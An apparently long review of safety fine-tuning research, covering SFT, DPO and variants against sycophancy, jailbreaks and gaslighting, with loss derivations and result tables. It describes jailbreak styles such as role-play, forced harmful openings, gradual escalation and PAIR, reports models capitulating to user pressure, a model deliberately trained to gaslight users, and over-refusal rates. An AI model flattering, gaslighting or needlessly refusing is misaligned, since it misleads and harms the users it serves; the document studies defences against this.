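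| Training | Avoided user's wrong answer | MMLU accuracy | ASR on ClearHarm | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | 90.3 | 67.8 | 98.1 |
| SFT on stale data | 81.4 | 66.4 | 11.2 | 87.5 |
| SFT on own clean answers | 89.2 | 89.1 | 2.9 | 73.1 |
| DPO | 73.0 | 89.6 | 3.5 | 63.8 |
| Activation consistency | 86.7 | 87.8 | 52.2 | 95.2 |

The stale answers in the sycophancy experiment came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much weaker model than Gemini. Training Gemini on them lowered its MMLU score by 24 points and made it more sycophantic. Gemini learned the answers' lower quality along with their firmness. The same answers did far less damage to four smaller Gemma models, which were closer to GPT-3.5-Turbo in ability.

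Stale data did not always do worse against harmful requests. In this test, the older answers came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, only one generation behind. The model trained on them was less resistant than the one trained on its own answers, but it answered more of the harmless requests, which were all written to look harmful. On Gemma 3 4B, stale data produced the more resistant model, with an attack success rate of 3.9%, compared with 33.7% for the model trained on its own answers. Stale data therefore seems to do serious harm mainly when the model that wrote it is much weaker than the one being trained.

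Gemini gained only 3 points on sycophancy, where it had little room to improve. Gemma 3 27B gained more, rising from 67.8% to 79.5% with no loss on MMLU. These are among the few controlled comparisons on models with more than 15 billion parameters.

Consistency training can only be as good as the model's answers to clean prompts. For harmful requests, Irpan and colleagues kept only those the model refused when they were stated plainly but answered when they were disguised. Without a filter, the method can make a model consistently unsafe, and *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching (2026)* cites later evidence that it can worsen existing misalignment. The text added to the prompt must also be something the model should ignore. If it contained a valid correction, training would teach the model to dismiss good reasons.

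### Safety reasoning before the reply

Yang, Shi and colleagues trained models to consider a request before answering it. Each of their safe responses begins with a summary of what the user wants, then states whether this falls under any of eight categories of harm and why, and ends with a refusal. Harmless examples begin with the same kind of assessment, followed by the original model's own answer. The loss adds the two parts:

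L = L_harmful + λ L_harmless

The weight λ sets how much the harmless examples count, and the team used λ = 1.

After training on the rewritten requests with reasoning, Mistral-7B's attack success rate fell from 72% to 2% on requests framed as role play and from 15% to 1% on requests that cited an authority. However, a version trained on the same requests without the reasoning did just as well, at 1% and 2%. The reasoning helped more with translated requests. Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate on Tamil requests was 23% without it and 2% with it. For the social tactics that manipulative users rely on, most of the benefit therefore seems to come from ordinary SFT on varied examples. The tests may overstate even this benefit, because the examples that guided the rewriting came from the same benchmark as the persuasion tests.

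The training reduced general ability only slightly on most measures. Llama's MMLU score fell by 2.5 points in the main results but by about 7 in the comparison of versions, where the same model has a higher starting score. Writing out the assessment also slows every reply, including harmless ones.

In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, adding reasoning to SFT cut Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate on StrongREJECT from 34.3% to 6.7%, but hardly changed it on WildJailbreak (47.8% and 45.3%). Ma and colleagues found that removing the explicit decision from their format weakened resistance much more than removing the assessment before it. A model may benefit more from stating a decision before it replies than from the reasoning that leads to that decision.

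### Warm replies to disagreeable users

Developers often want a model to sound warm, especially in products that offer emotional support. Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that SFT on warm replies made models more sycophantic and less accurate. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) asked whether such training also weakens refusals, and whether training on different conversations could prevent this.

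They started from ordinary chat logs and had GPT-4o rewrite them in three ways. One version made only the assistant's replies warmer. Another made only the user blunt, sceptical and hard to please. The paired version did both, with assistant replies that stay warm and defuse the situation without giving in to hostility. Each version had about 3,000 examples, with no safety labels. The table shows the percentage of 300 harmful instructions that the trained models complied with.

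| Training data | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 95.7 | 40.3 | 60.7 |
| Warm assistant | 51.7 | 56.3 | 49.0 | 36.0 |
| Disagreeable user | 18.0 | 22.3 | 35.7 | 32.3 |
| Disagreeable user, warm assistant | 42.3 | 27.7 | 41.3 | 26.7 |

Warmth training weakened refusals in two models and strengthened them in the other two. Llama had received very little safety training, so almost any assistant-style data might have helped it. The paired version complied less than the warm version on all four models, but the difference was statistically significant only for Llama after correction for multiple comparisons. On SmolLM3 and Qwen, the paired version still complied slightly more than the untrained model.

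Changing only the user's side of the conversation gave the lowest compliance on three of the four models. It made Qwen and Mistral less warm than before training, whereas the paired version made all four models warmer. A developer who needs resistance more than warmth might therefore do better to leave the assistant's replies unchanged.

Cheung and Yang repeated the comparison with 1,000 mental-health conversations. The paired version of every model again complied with harmful instructions less often than the warm version. However, Qwen complied with 66.0% of them after paired training, up from 51.0% before any training.

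These rates depend on a crude test, which counts a reply as compliant unless it contains one of about 30 refusal phrases. It counts a gentle redirection without any of these phrases as a failure and an apology followed by harmful help as a success. One of the published examples of a warm refusal is not very firm, since the model apologises and says it isn't sure what the user means. The main experiments also didn't test sustained pressure. A pilot with 50 longer conversations found harmful replies in 6% with warmth training and 2% with paired training, a difference of two conversations.

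## Preference optimisation on pairs of replies

Unlike SFT, preference optimisation trains the model on the tempting reply as well as the safe one.

### Building the pairs

In the pair for the seating puzzle, the chosen reply stays with Ana and the rejected one switches to Ben. Developers can collect realistic rejected replies by putting pressure on the model and keeping the replies in which it gives in. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) uses pairs built from each model's own behaviour, with 233 to 1,006 pairs per model for resisting pressure.

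If the user is wrong in every pair, a model can reduce its loss by always disagreeing. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) therefore makes two pairs from each trivia question. In one, the user proposes a wrong answer and the chosen reply corrects them. In the other, the user proposes the right answer and the chosen reply agrees.

### From a reward to the DPO loss

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older way to learn from pairs, needs a separate reward model to score the chat model's replies. This takes a lot of compute and is sometimes unstable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to pursue the same objective using only the pairs.

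A reward model is reliable only for replies similar to those in its training data. The older method therefore subtracts a penalty when the chat model moves away from the reference model, usually the SFT checkpoint. If r(x, y) is the reward for reply y to conversation history x, the developer maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log [p_θ(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)]

over the replies that the model writes. Here p_θ is the model in training, p_ref is the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model under this objective is

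p*(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

This formula starts from the reference model's probabilities and shifts them towards replies with a high reward. Dividing by Z(x) makes them add up to one. Z(x) is a sum over every possible reply, so it is impractical to compute, but rearranging the formula expresses the reward through probabilities:

r(x, y) = β log [p*(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

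Rafailov and colleagues combine this with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons. It assumes that a rater prefers the safe reply s to the bad reply b with probability σ(r(x, s) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Z(x) is the same for both replies, so it cancels out. Putting the model in training in place of p* gives the DPO loss for one pair:

L = −log σ(m)

m = β × (log [p_θ(s | x) / p_ref(s | x)] − log [p_θ(b | x) / p_ref(b | x)])

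The margin m is β times the increase in the safe reply's log-probability, relative to the bad reply's, since training began. With a smaller β, the model has to move further from the reference to reach the same margin. A margin of 1.2 requires a relative increase of 12 when β is 0.1, but only 2.4 when β is 0.5.

### A worked example

Suppose β is 0.1, and the reference model gives the safe reply a log-probability of −40 and the bad reply −35. Each value is a sum over all the tokens in the reply, so even a natural reply has a very low log-probability. The table shows two possible results of training.

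| | Safe reply | Bad reply | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −40 | −35 | 0 | 0.693 |
| After training, result A | −38 | −45 | 1.2 | 0.263 |
| After training, result B | −44 | −57 | 1.8 | 0.153 |

Before training, the model is identical to the reference, so the margin is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. The loss starts at this value for every pair, no matter which reply is initially more likely. In this example, the bad reply is initially about 150 times as likely as the safe one.

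In result A, the safe reply's log-probability rises by 2 and the bad reply's falls by 10, so the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 10) = 1.2. The safe reply is about seven times as likely as before training, which is what the developer wants.

In result B, the log-probability of the safe reply falls by 4 and that of the bad reply falls by 22. The margin is 0.1 × (−4 + 22) = 1.8, and the loss is lower than in result A. But the safe reply is only about 1/55 as likely as it was before training.

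DPO trains the model to raise the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, so the loss can improve even when both become less likely. Other replies then become more likely. This does no harm if those replies also defend Ana in different words, but if they give in to the user, the model has become worse despite the lower loss.

The loss can fall while the model still favours the bad reply. If the log-probabilities of the safe and bad replies move to −39 and −36, the loss falls to 0.598, but the bad reply is still about 20 times as likely as the safe one.

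The size of each update is proportional to σ(−m), where m is the pair's margin. This factor falls from 0.50 at the start of training, when the margin is 0, to 0.23 at a margin of 1.2 and 0.14 at 1.8, so pairs with small or negative margins affect training most. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this weighting could make a model's output degenerate.

### When safe replies become less likely

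Result B is common in practice. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement and show that it can make a model less safe. In a small experiment, they trained OLMo-1B to prefer the one-word answer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers whose probability rose most.

One experiment used DPO to train two chat models to refuse harmful requests. Each model wrote two replies to every request, and refusals were ranked above compliant replies. After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of the requests, both replies were refusals. Making one refusal in a pair less likely also made the other, similar refusal less likely, and harmful replies became more likely.

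Razin and colleagues attribute the problem to pairs of replies that the model represents internally in similar ways. They score each pair by summing the model's internal vectors over the tokens of each reply, taking the inner product of the two sums, and subtracting the squared length of the chosen reply's sum. Pairs with high scores caused the largest falls in the chosen reply's probability. The number of edits needed to turn one reply into the other did not predict these falls. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores increased refusals. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop in the chosen reply's probability, but increased refusals less.

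These results favour teaching resistance to manipulation with pairs in which one reply holds firm and the other gives in. Pairs of firm replies that differ only in tone are riskier, though they might seem a good way to teach politeness.

Researchers are still working out why displacement happens. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes it to the lack of normalisation in DPO's implicit reward, and adds a term that helps conserve the combined probability of the two replies. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows that, in a model with only 410 million parameters, probability moves to outputs the model already strongly favoured. If the same happens in a model that tends to give in, those outputs could well be apologies. The risk is probably greatest for questions with few correct replies. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes this point about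 maths and reasoning, where several earlier studies found that DPO lowered performance.

### DOOR

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, blame DPO's shrinking updates. Once the margin is large, DPO hardly raises the safe reply any further, even if that reply is still unlikely. Their method, DOOR, separates learning to refuse from unlearning the harmful reply:

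L = −log p_θ(s | x, first k tokens of b) − (2/β) log σ(−β log [p_θ(b | x) / p_ref(b | x)])

The first term is SFT on a refusal that follows a harmful opening of random length, much like Qi and colleagues' recovery examples. It keeps raising the refusal's probability regardless of the harmful reply's probability. The second term lowers the harmful reply's probability relative to the reference model, and weakens as that probability falls. A variant called W-DOOR gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for refusing, such as "cannot" after a harmful opening. The team also trained on harmless conversations to preserve general ability.

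The table shows attack success rates in per cent, so lower is better. In the first test, the researchers forced each reply to begin harmfully. In the second, a conversation moved gradually from harmless topics to a harmful request.

| Training | Llama-3-8B, forced opening | Llama-3-8B, gradual | Gemma-2-2B, forced opening | Gemma-2-2B, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 52.1 | 34.6 | 55.4 |
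| DPO | 21.0 | 52.1 | 6.0 | 44.6 |
| DOOR | 5.5 | 48.9 | 0.9 | 52.5 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4 | 44.7 | 0.5 | 34.7 |

After a harmful opening, DPO made safe tokens less likely than they were in the original model, as the diagnosis predicts. DOOR handled forced openings much better, but most of the gain seems to come from its refusal term, since SFT on recovery examples alone achieved 7.1% on Llama and 1.0% on Gemma.

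DOOR did much worse on the gradual conversations, which are closer to what a manipulative user does. It barely helped Llama and did worse than DPO on Gemma. W-DOOR did better on both models, though it refused slightly more often than DOOR on XSTest, a test of over-refusal. Zhao, Cai and colleagues suggest that all the methods did poorly on these conversations because the refusal training included no long conversations.

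### Balanced DPO

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, offer a different diagnosis. They argue that a model often "comprehends" one reply in a pair better than the other and overfits to it, instead of learning what makes one reply preferable. They measure comprehension by mutual information:

I(x, y) = H(y) − H(y | x)

H is the model's average uncertainty about the next token, so I(x, y) measures how much seeing the request reduces that uncertainty. The team split 20,000 pairs into two halves by the gap in mutual information between the replies, and ran DPO on each half. The half with larger gaps produced larger margins but less safe models, so a large margin was a poor guide to safety here too. On Mistral-7B, the model trained on that half scored 1.3 points lower on StrongREJECT and 4 points lower on the harmful requests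 in XSTest.

Balanced DPO multiplies the two log-ratios in the DPO margin by separate weights:

λ_s = 2 I(x, b)^α / (I(x, s)^α + I(x, b)^α)

λ_b = 2 I(x, s)^α / (I(x, s)^α + I(x, b)^α)

The reply with higher mutual information gets the lower weight. With α at 1.5, the value the team used, a safe reply with twice the mutual information of the bad one gets a weight of 0.52, and the bad reply gets 1.48. Another factor keeps the overall strength of the updates similar to that of ordinary DPO.

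The next table gives the percentage of safe replies, so higher is better. StrongREJECT here consists of plainly stated harmful requests. In PAIR, another model rewrites a request up to 20 times to get past the tested model's refusals.

| Test | Model | Before | DPO | Balanced DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | Qwen2-7B | 80.5 | 84.0 | 92.0 |
| | Mistral-7B | 47.1 | 70.3 | 73.5 |
| | Vicuna-7B | 67.5 | 78.9 | 85.6 |
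| PAIR | Qwen2-7B | 58.0 | 76.0 | 80.0 |
| | Mistral-7B | 32.0 | 72.0 | 80.0 |
| | Vicuna-7B | 44.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

Balanced DPO improved on DPO by 3 to 8 points on StrongREJECT, and it also beat SafeDPO, another safety-focused variant, on all three models. The PAIR test used only 50 requests, so the 2-point gain on Vicuna comes from a single request. Scores for maths, factual questions and other general abilities stayed close to DPO's. But the team used only the harmful half of XSTest, so these results don't show whether the models also refused more harmless requests.

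On Qwen2, the weights alone raised the StrongREJECT score from DPO's 84.0% to 85.3%, the scaling factor alone raised it to 86.6%, and the two together raised it to 92.0%. The diagnosis explains why the weights should help, but less clearly why they help much only when combined with the scaling factor.

Balanced DPO and DOOR also differ in how strongly they raise the probability of the safe reply. For harmful requests, the models tended to have higher mutual information with the safe reply, so Balanced DPO often raises its probability less than ordinary DPO does. DOOR is designed to raise it more. Both methods beat ordinary DPO in most of their own tests, but those tests used different models and data, and Zhao, Wang and colleagues did not include DOOR in their comparison. The evidence that developers can improve on ordinary DPO is therefore stronger than the evidence for either explanation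 of its weakness.

### How many pairs a developer needs

Collecting pairs costs money, so developers need to know how many are enough. To find out, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called Egida, described in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*. It contains 2,949 harmful requests on 27 topics, which they expanded to 61,830 by rewriting them in 18 attack styles. The rejected replies were each model's own unsafe answers, and the chosen replies were safe answers from two unrelated models. This produced 2,153 to 6,410 pairs per model.

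The team applied DPO to four released chat models, including two with 70 and 72 billion parameters, much larger than the models in most studies of this kind. Attack success rates fell by 10 to 30 points on topics and attack styles that did not appear in training. Three of the models made most of their gains within the first 2,000 pairs, while Qwen-2.5-7B improved steadily as the data grew. The largest training runs cost about $3 for the small models and $20 for the large ones.

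The number of pairs mattered more than their variety. The researchers trained on one to six groups of topics and one to twelve attack styles. More variety helped in some cases, but not significantly overall. Model family also mattered more than size. After training on 1,000 pairs, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than Qwen-2.5-72B, and the researchers found nothing in the developers' technical reports to explain this.

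Training on more pairs can make a model refuse more harmless requests. Llama-3.1-70B, the safest model after training, refused more than 20% of them after training on close to 4,000 pairs. The team nevertheless advises against mixing harmless requests into the training pairs. That may suit a developer who stops training early, but the data then has no examples to discourage over-refusal.

The figure of 2,000 pairs is at best a rough guide to how many are needed to train resistance to manipulation. All four models had already been through SFT and preference optimisation, so the pairs strengthened existing refusals. The attack styles were mostly fixed templates that disguise a request, and training a model to resist a user who presses for ten turns may require different data, and more of it.

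### Who writes the replies

Developers often take the chosen replies from a strong model and the rejected ones from a weaker model or the model in training. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that this pairing can work badly for safety. They trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with SFT and then DPO, using the same 10,000 prompts but different sources of replies. The table shows attack success rates in per cent for three of the models.

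| Chosen reply | Rejected reply | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B v0.3 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's | The model's own | 56 | 52 | 66 |
| The model's own best | The model's own worst | 16 | 3 | 29 |

A reward model picked the best and worst replies in the second row. This method gave the lowest attack success rate on all six models, while general abilities barely depended on the source.

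With GPT-4o's replies, the DPO loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps, and a simple classifier could separate the chosen replies from the rejected ones almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learned superficial differences between the two sources of replies instead of what made a reply safe. They did not identify those differences. In a similar set of pairs with human-chosen replies, matching the length or relevance of the replies and cleaning up their format did not solve the problem.

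Replies from other models don't always cause this failure. Egida's chosen replies came from other models, as did the replies in a human-labelled set that Razin and colleagues used without any drop in refusals. Still, having one model write both replies removes many irrelevant differences between them. One reply should also give in to the user's pressure while the other resists it, because pairs that are too similar can cause displacement.

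Preference pairs can also make a model more sycophantic because of who wrote the replies, even when the pairs look neutral. Blank and colleagues traced this effect in OLMo 3, whose capitulation rate rose sharply during DPO. In nearly half of its roughly 260,000 pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen reply and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one, so that the model could learn from the difference in quality. But when users objected vaguely, the larger writer gave in 13.6% of the time and the smaller one 0.6%.

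Training OLMo 3's SFT checkpoint on these pairs alone raised its capitulation rate from 12.5% to 38.1%. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the smaller model's replies became the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%.

The DPO loss helps explain the transfer. If model C writes every chosen reply and model R writes every rejected one, the reward that best fits the labels is log [p_C(y) / p_R(y)], which is high for replies that C is much more likely to write than R. Training therefore moves the model towards C's habits and away from R's, including how readily each gives in to pressure. Across 15 combinations of writers, the log-ratio of C's and R's capitulation rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the trained models' capitulation rates.

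Reading the pairs would not have revealed the problem. Only 4% had more than one turn, and only 11 pairs involved a user correcting a fact. When exactly one reply in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that reply was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious pairs, ranked by their effect on the model's internal activity, did not reduce capitulation.

By contrast, DPO slightly reduced capitulation in Tülu 3, whose preference pairs came from a large pool of models and were judged by a GPT model. When Blank and colleagues replaced those replies with ones from the same two Qwen models, DPO raised the capitulation rate from 11.4% after SFT to 27.0%.

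Switching to another preference method didn't help. Six alternatives to DPO produced rates of 32% to 45% in OLMo 3. One of them was ORPO, which had done well against harmful requests in Nguyen and colleagues' tests. SFT on the chosen replies alone raised the rate less, to 21.3%.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues measured how strongly each training dataset activated an internal direction linked to sycophancy. For all three of their models, the four highest-scoring datasets were SFT datasets. This supports their view that SFT is the larger source of sycophancy, but scoring texts this way could miss a tendency spread over many small differences between two writers' replies.

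Blank and colleagues recommend choosing writers with similar levels of sycophancy, for example by having a judge select replies from a large pool. This reduces the risk but does not remove it, as training on the judged half of OLMo 3's pairs still raised the capitulation rate to 21.1%. Swapping the labels is not a practical remedy. It cut MMLU accuracy from 56.3% to 39.3%, partly because many answers became unreadable, and the model still gave in 81.7% of the time when the user named a wrong answer.

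The effect also depends on the amount of data. With 10,000 of the Qwen pairs, OLMo 3's capitulation rate was 14.3%, barely above its starting point, and it took about 75,000 pairs to match the official DPO model. A set of one or two thousand resistance pairs is probably too small to pass on much sycophancy, so the general preference data that a developer uses alongside it is the greater danger. Blank and colleagues trained only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and tested them only on factual multiple-choice questions, so the amounts of data needed could be quite different for larger models or other kinds of pressure.

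## A two-stage defence against gaslighting, step by step

In *Can a Large Language Model be a Gaslighter?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) added SFT and DPO one at a time, so they could measure how much each helped prevent gaslighting. Most of the improvement came from SFT, and the largest part of it came from changing the conversation history in the SFT examples.

### An assistant that gaslights its user

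The word "gaslighting" comes from a 1944 film in which a husband dims the gaslights and tells his wife she is imagining it. *A Theoretical Framework for Studying the Phenomenon of Gaslighting* (2025) defines gaslighting as psychological manipulation that, over time, makes a victim doubt their sense of reality. Willis Klein, a psychology researcher quoted in McGill University's *Researchers delve into how gaslighting works* (2025), says gaslighting could happen to anyone who trusts the wrong person.

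Li and colleagues use "gaslighting" to describe replies that lead users to doubt themselves or think badly of themselves. In one of their examples, a keen traveller mentions failing a maths test, and the model suggests that their passion for travel may have distracted them. The reply is polite, so a filter for abusive language would probably let it through. When the team trained a model to gaslight, a standard toxicity classifier flagged only 5 of its 868 test replies.

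In this experiment, the user is the victim and the assistant is the possible gaslighter. The model reads a conversation in which the assistant has already been gaslighting the user, and the test measures whether its next reply continues the gaslighting. *GASLIGHTBENCH* uses "gaslighting" for a different problem, and tests whether flattery, false citations and similar tactics from users make models abandon easily checked facts. Li and colleagues' experiment does not test this, so a model could do well on it and still give in to the user on the seating puzzle.

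ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo), not the models being tested, wrote the gaslighting messages in these histories. The team presented them to each model as the assistant's earlier replies. The results therefore show how well a model recovers from a bad history, but not how easily a user could create one.

### The conversations

The dataset contains 2,000 generated conversations. Each combines a situation, such as joining a knitting club, with a short user profile, such as someone in debt who has knitted themselves a sweater. The team generated 5,011 situations and kept 2,000 that differed as much as possible in meaning. ChatGPT wrote both sides of each conversation, casting the assistant as a psychologist who undermines the user. The user starts in one of 30 negative moods and often accepts the criticism.

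The conversations average 14.5 messages, about half of them from the assistant. The team grouped similar conversations before splitting them into 1,752 for training, 124 for validation and 124 for testing, to minimise overlap between the sets.

ChatGPT then rewrote the assistant's messages to be supportive and left the user's messages unchanged. In an example from Li and colleagues' conference slides, a user says they have been knitting for a few months. The gaslighting assistant tells them they spend all their time knitting instead of being productive, while the rewritten message says it is wonderful to see them enjoy a new activity. In both versions, the user then says they could be more productive, which follows naturally from the criticism but is an odd response to the praise.

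### The three strategies

The team compared three ways of training on this material:

| Strategy | Conversation history | Training |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Supportive | SFT on the supportive reply |
| S2 | Gaslighting | SFT on the supportive reply |
| S3 | Gaslighting | S2, then DPO to favour the supportive reply over the gaslighting one |

In the knitting example, the next supportive reply says that money troubles are common and praises the user's dedication. The model learns to write this reply after an earlier compliment in S1 and after the remark about being unproductive in S2. S3 then adds a preference pair in which the supportive reply is chosen over the original gaslighting reply, which asks whether the user's debt has to do with how they manage their finances.

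Li and colleagues describe S2 as training on a mixture of gaslighting and safe data. The gaslighting messages serve only as context, and the SFT loss covers only the supportive reply, so the model isn't trained to write gaslighting replies. S1 and S2 therefore have the same target replies, and comparing them isolates the effect of the history.

S3 uses the S2 checkpoint as its reference model and sets β to 0.05. ChatGPT wrote both replies in every pair, which avoids the mismatch between writers that undermined DPO in experiments by Wang, Chen and colleagues.

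The three models were Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat, all from 2023. The team trained them with LoRA, which adds a small set of parameters and trains only those, leaving the rest fixed. S1 and S2 each took about an hour, and S3 took about four.

### Calculating the score

Each version of each model wrote a reply at every assistant turn in the test conversations, 868 replies in total. GPT-4 rated each reply from 0 to 5 on eight scales. Two were positive: how supportive and how empathetic the reply was. The other six were how far it could cause self-doubt, depression, self-blame, confusion, anxiety and low self-esteem. Subtracting each of these six ratings from 5 makes higher numbers better on every scale, and the overall score is the average of the eight:

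score = [supportive + empathetic + (30 − sum of the six negative ratings)] / 8

Before training, Vicuna averaged 3.49 for support and 3.36 for empathy, and its six negative ratings added up to 6.60. Its score was therefore (3.49 + 3.36 + 23.40) / 8, or 3.78. The next table gives the scores calculated this way from the published ratings, with gains over the untrained model in brackets.

| Model | Before | S1 | S2 | S3 |
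|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 3.78 | 4.10 (8.5%) | 4.60 (21.7%) | 4.77 (26.2%) |
| Mistral | 4.26 | 4.53 (6.3%) | 4.73 (11.0%) | 4.76 (11.5%) |
| Llama 2 | 4.31 | 4.52 (4.8%) | 4.69 (8.7%) | 4.73 (9.6%) |
| Mean gain | | 6.5% | 13.8% | 15.8% |

The paper's abstract reports an improvement of 12.05%, which is the average of all nine gains. The slides list 12% as the improvement for S3, but the average for S3 is 15.8%.

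On average, S2 achieved 13.8 of those 15.8 points without preference optimisation. Changing the history, which is the only difference between S1 and S2, added 7.3 points, and DPO added 2.0.

DPO helped Vicuna, the weakest of the three models, the most. It raised Vicuna's score by 0.17, compared with 0.02 for Mistral and 0.04 for Llama 2. A model that already scores 4.7 out of 5 has little room to improve, but this doesn't fully explain the difference, because DPO closed 43% of Vicuna's gap to a perfect score and only 9% of Mistral's and 12% of Llama 2's.

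Most of the improvement came from replies becoming less harmful rather than warmer. Vicuna's self-doubt rating fell from 1.69 to 1.30 with S1, 0.57 with S2 and 0.36 with S3. Llama 2's empathy rating barely changed, from 4.19 before training to 4.23 after S3.

ChatGPT scored 4.38 on the test, better than any of the untrained models but worse than all three after S2, even though ChatGPT had written the supportive replies they learned from. It evidently wrote better replies when asked to rewrite a conversation than when it had to continue one that had already gone wrong.

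The team also reversed the training, teaching the models to favour gaslighting replies. This lowered their scores by 27% to 32%, and SFT followed by DPO did more damage than SFT alone. DPO therefore strengthened the effect of SFT in both the defensive and the reversed training.

### Why the history matters

With S1, the model only practises being supportive when the assistant has been supportive all along. It can get these examples right by continuing in the same tone, but in the test, doing so means gaslighting the user. S2 includes cases where the model has to break with its apparent earlier behaviour, which probably explains why S2 did so much better.

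The effect of history length fits this explanation. Scores for the untrained Vicuna and Mistral fell as the gaslighting history grew longer. The decline was almost steady up to about 13 messages for Vicuna and 9 for Mistral, then levelled off. Few test conversations went beyond 15 messages, so the trend past that point is unclear. All three strategies made the models less sensitive to history length.

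Factual conversations show a similar effect. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) tested several remedies after a simulated user had repeatedly pushed a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. The experiment covered seven models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on two sets of questions, for 14 combinations. Having the user retract the claim, telling the model to disregard it, or asking the model to check its own answer restored normal behaviour in only two or three of the 14. Replacing the history with a neutral summary worked in 11, and deleting it worked in all 14. When Shnaidman removed the pressuring turns one at a time, the models improved gradually but returned to normal only after the last one was gone.

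*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that models' replies kept becoming less safe as conversations went on, even while the simulated user's messages became more innocuous. This suggests that the replies depended on earlier turns as well as the latest message, probably because a model's earlier concessions make further ones more likely.

These results suggest that developers can't rely on telling a model to ignore the earlier conversation. Deleting the history is more reliable, but someone has to notice the problem first, and the user loses the conversation. Training on bad histories avoids both drawbacks, although Shnaidman did not test training.

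S2 also has a weakness. Its supportive replies come from conversations in which the assistant was kind from the start, so they are unlikely to include a retraction or apology for anything the assistant said earlier. If the assistant has just called a user unproductive, the user may need to hear that the remark was unfair, but a model trained on these replies might only change its tone.

The bad histories also came from ChatGPT rather than the models being trained. *Self-ReSET* (2026), which concerns models that reason before they answer, cites earlier findings that SFT on fixed examples of recovery works less well than DPO or reinforcement learning, because the mistakes in those examples differ from the model's own. Li and colleagues' results show that SFT on another model's mistakes can still help a lot, at least when the test contains mistakes from the same source.

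### Dangerous questions

To see whether the training affected other kinds of safety, the team asked each model 200 harmful questions from the DangerousQA set. They asked each question with and without a prompt for step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent, so lower is better.

| Model | Question | Before | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | Plain | 49.4 | 21.1 | 32.7 | 25.0 |
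| Vicuna | With reasoning | 87.8 | 73.3 | 43.4 | 38.5 |
| Mistral | Plain | 29.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Mistral | With reasoning | 32.6 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

Llama 2 answered almost none of the questions before or after training. The other two models answered far fewer after training, although the training data was emotional conversations not designed to teach refusals. On Vicuna, S1 did slightly better than S3 on plain questions, by about eight questions, but S3 did much better with reasoning prompts. S2's clear advantage over S1 on gaslighting therefore did not carry over consistently to dangerous questions.

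Li and colleagues suggest that not gaslighting is a more fundamental standard than not answering dangerous questions, so a model that learns the first also improves on the second. But training Mistral to gaslight also made it safer on plain questions, cutting its attack success rate from 29.0% to 11.0% with SFT and 12.0% with SFT and DPO. Part of the improvement may therefore come from training on this kind of conversation, whether the replies are supportive or gaslighting. A model that has learned to talk about people's feelings might do so instead of answering the question. This can't be the whole explanation, because with reasoning prompts the gaslighting versions of Mistral answered 27% to 30% of the questions, compared with 1.0% to 2.5% for the supportive versions.

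### General helpfulness

The team tested helpfulness only on Vicuna, using MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight areas. A judge model scores the answers out of 10. Vicuna's average score fell from 6.11 before training to 5.92 with S1, 5.99 with S2 and 6.04 with S3. S3, the most resistant version, lost the least, about 1%.

Marks in some areas changed more than the averages. Vicuna's role-play mark fell from 7.35 to 6.15 with S1 and was 7.05 with S3. Its mark for science and engineering rose from 7.10 to 7.85 with S1 and was 7.15 with S3. Each area has only ten questions, so some of this is probably chance. Li and colleagues suspect that the rewritten conversations are less fluent than the originals, which would explain why S1, where the model reads and writes only rewritten replies, did worst.

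The team used SFT and DPO to train a version of Vicuna to gaslight, and it scored 6.17 on MT-Bench, higher than the original model. Developers therefore can't tell from MT-Bench whether a model treats its users badly, and one who checked only this score would have preferred the gaslighting version.

### What the comparison leaves out

Adding DPO after S2 helped a little, but no model in the study received DPO without SFT first, so it is unclear whether DPO alone would have achieved most of the same improvement. S3 also took about four hours of training, compared with one for S2, and the team did not test whether more SFT would have helped as much. The 2.0 points attributed to DPO may therefore partly reflect the extra training.

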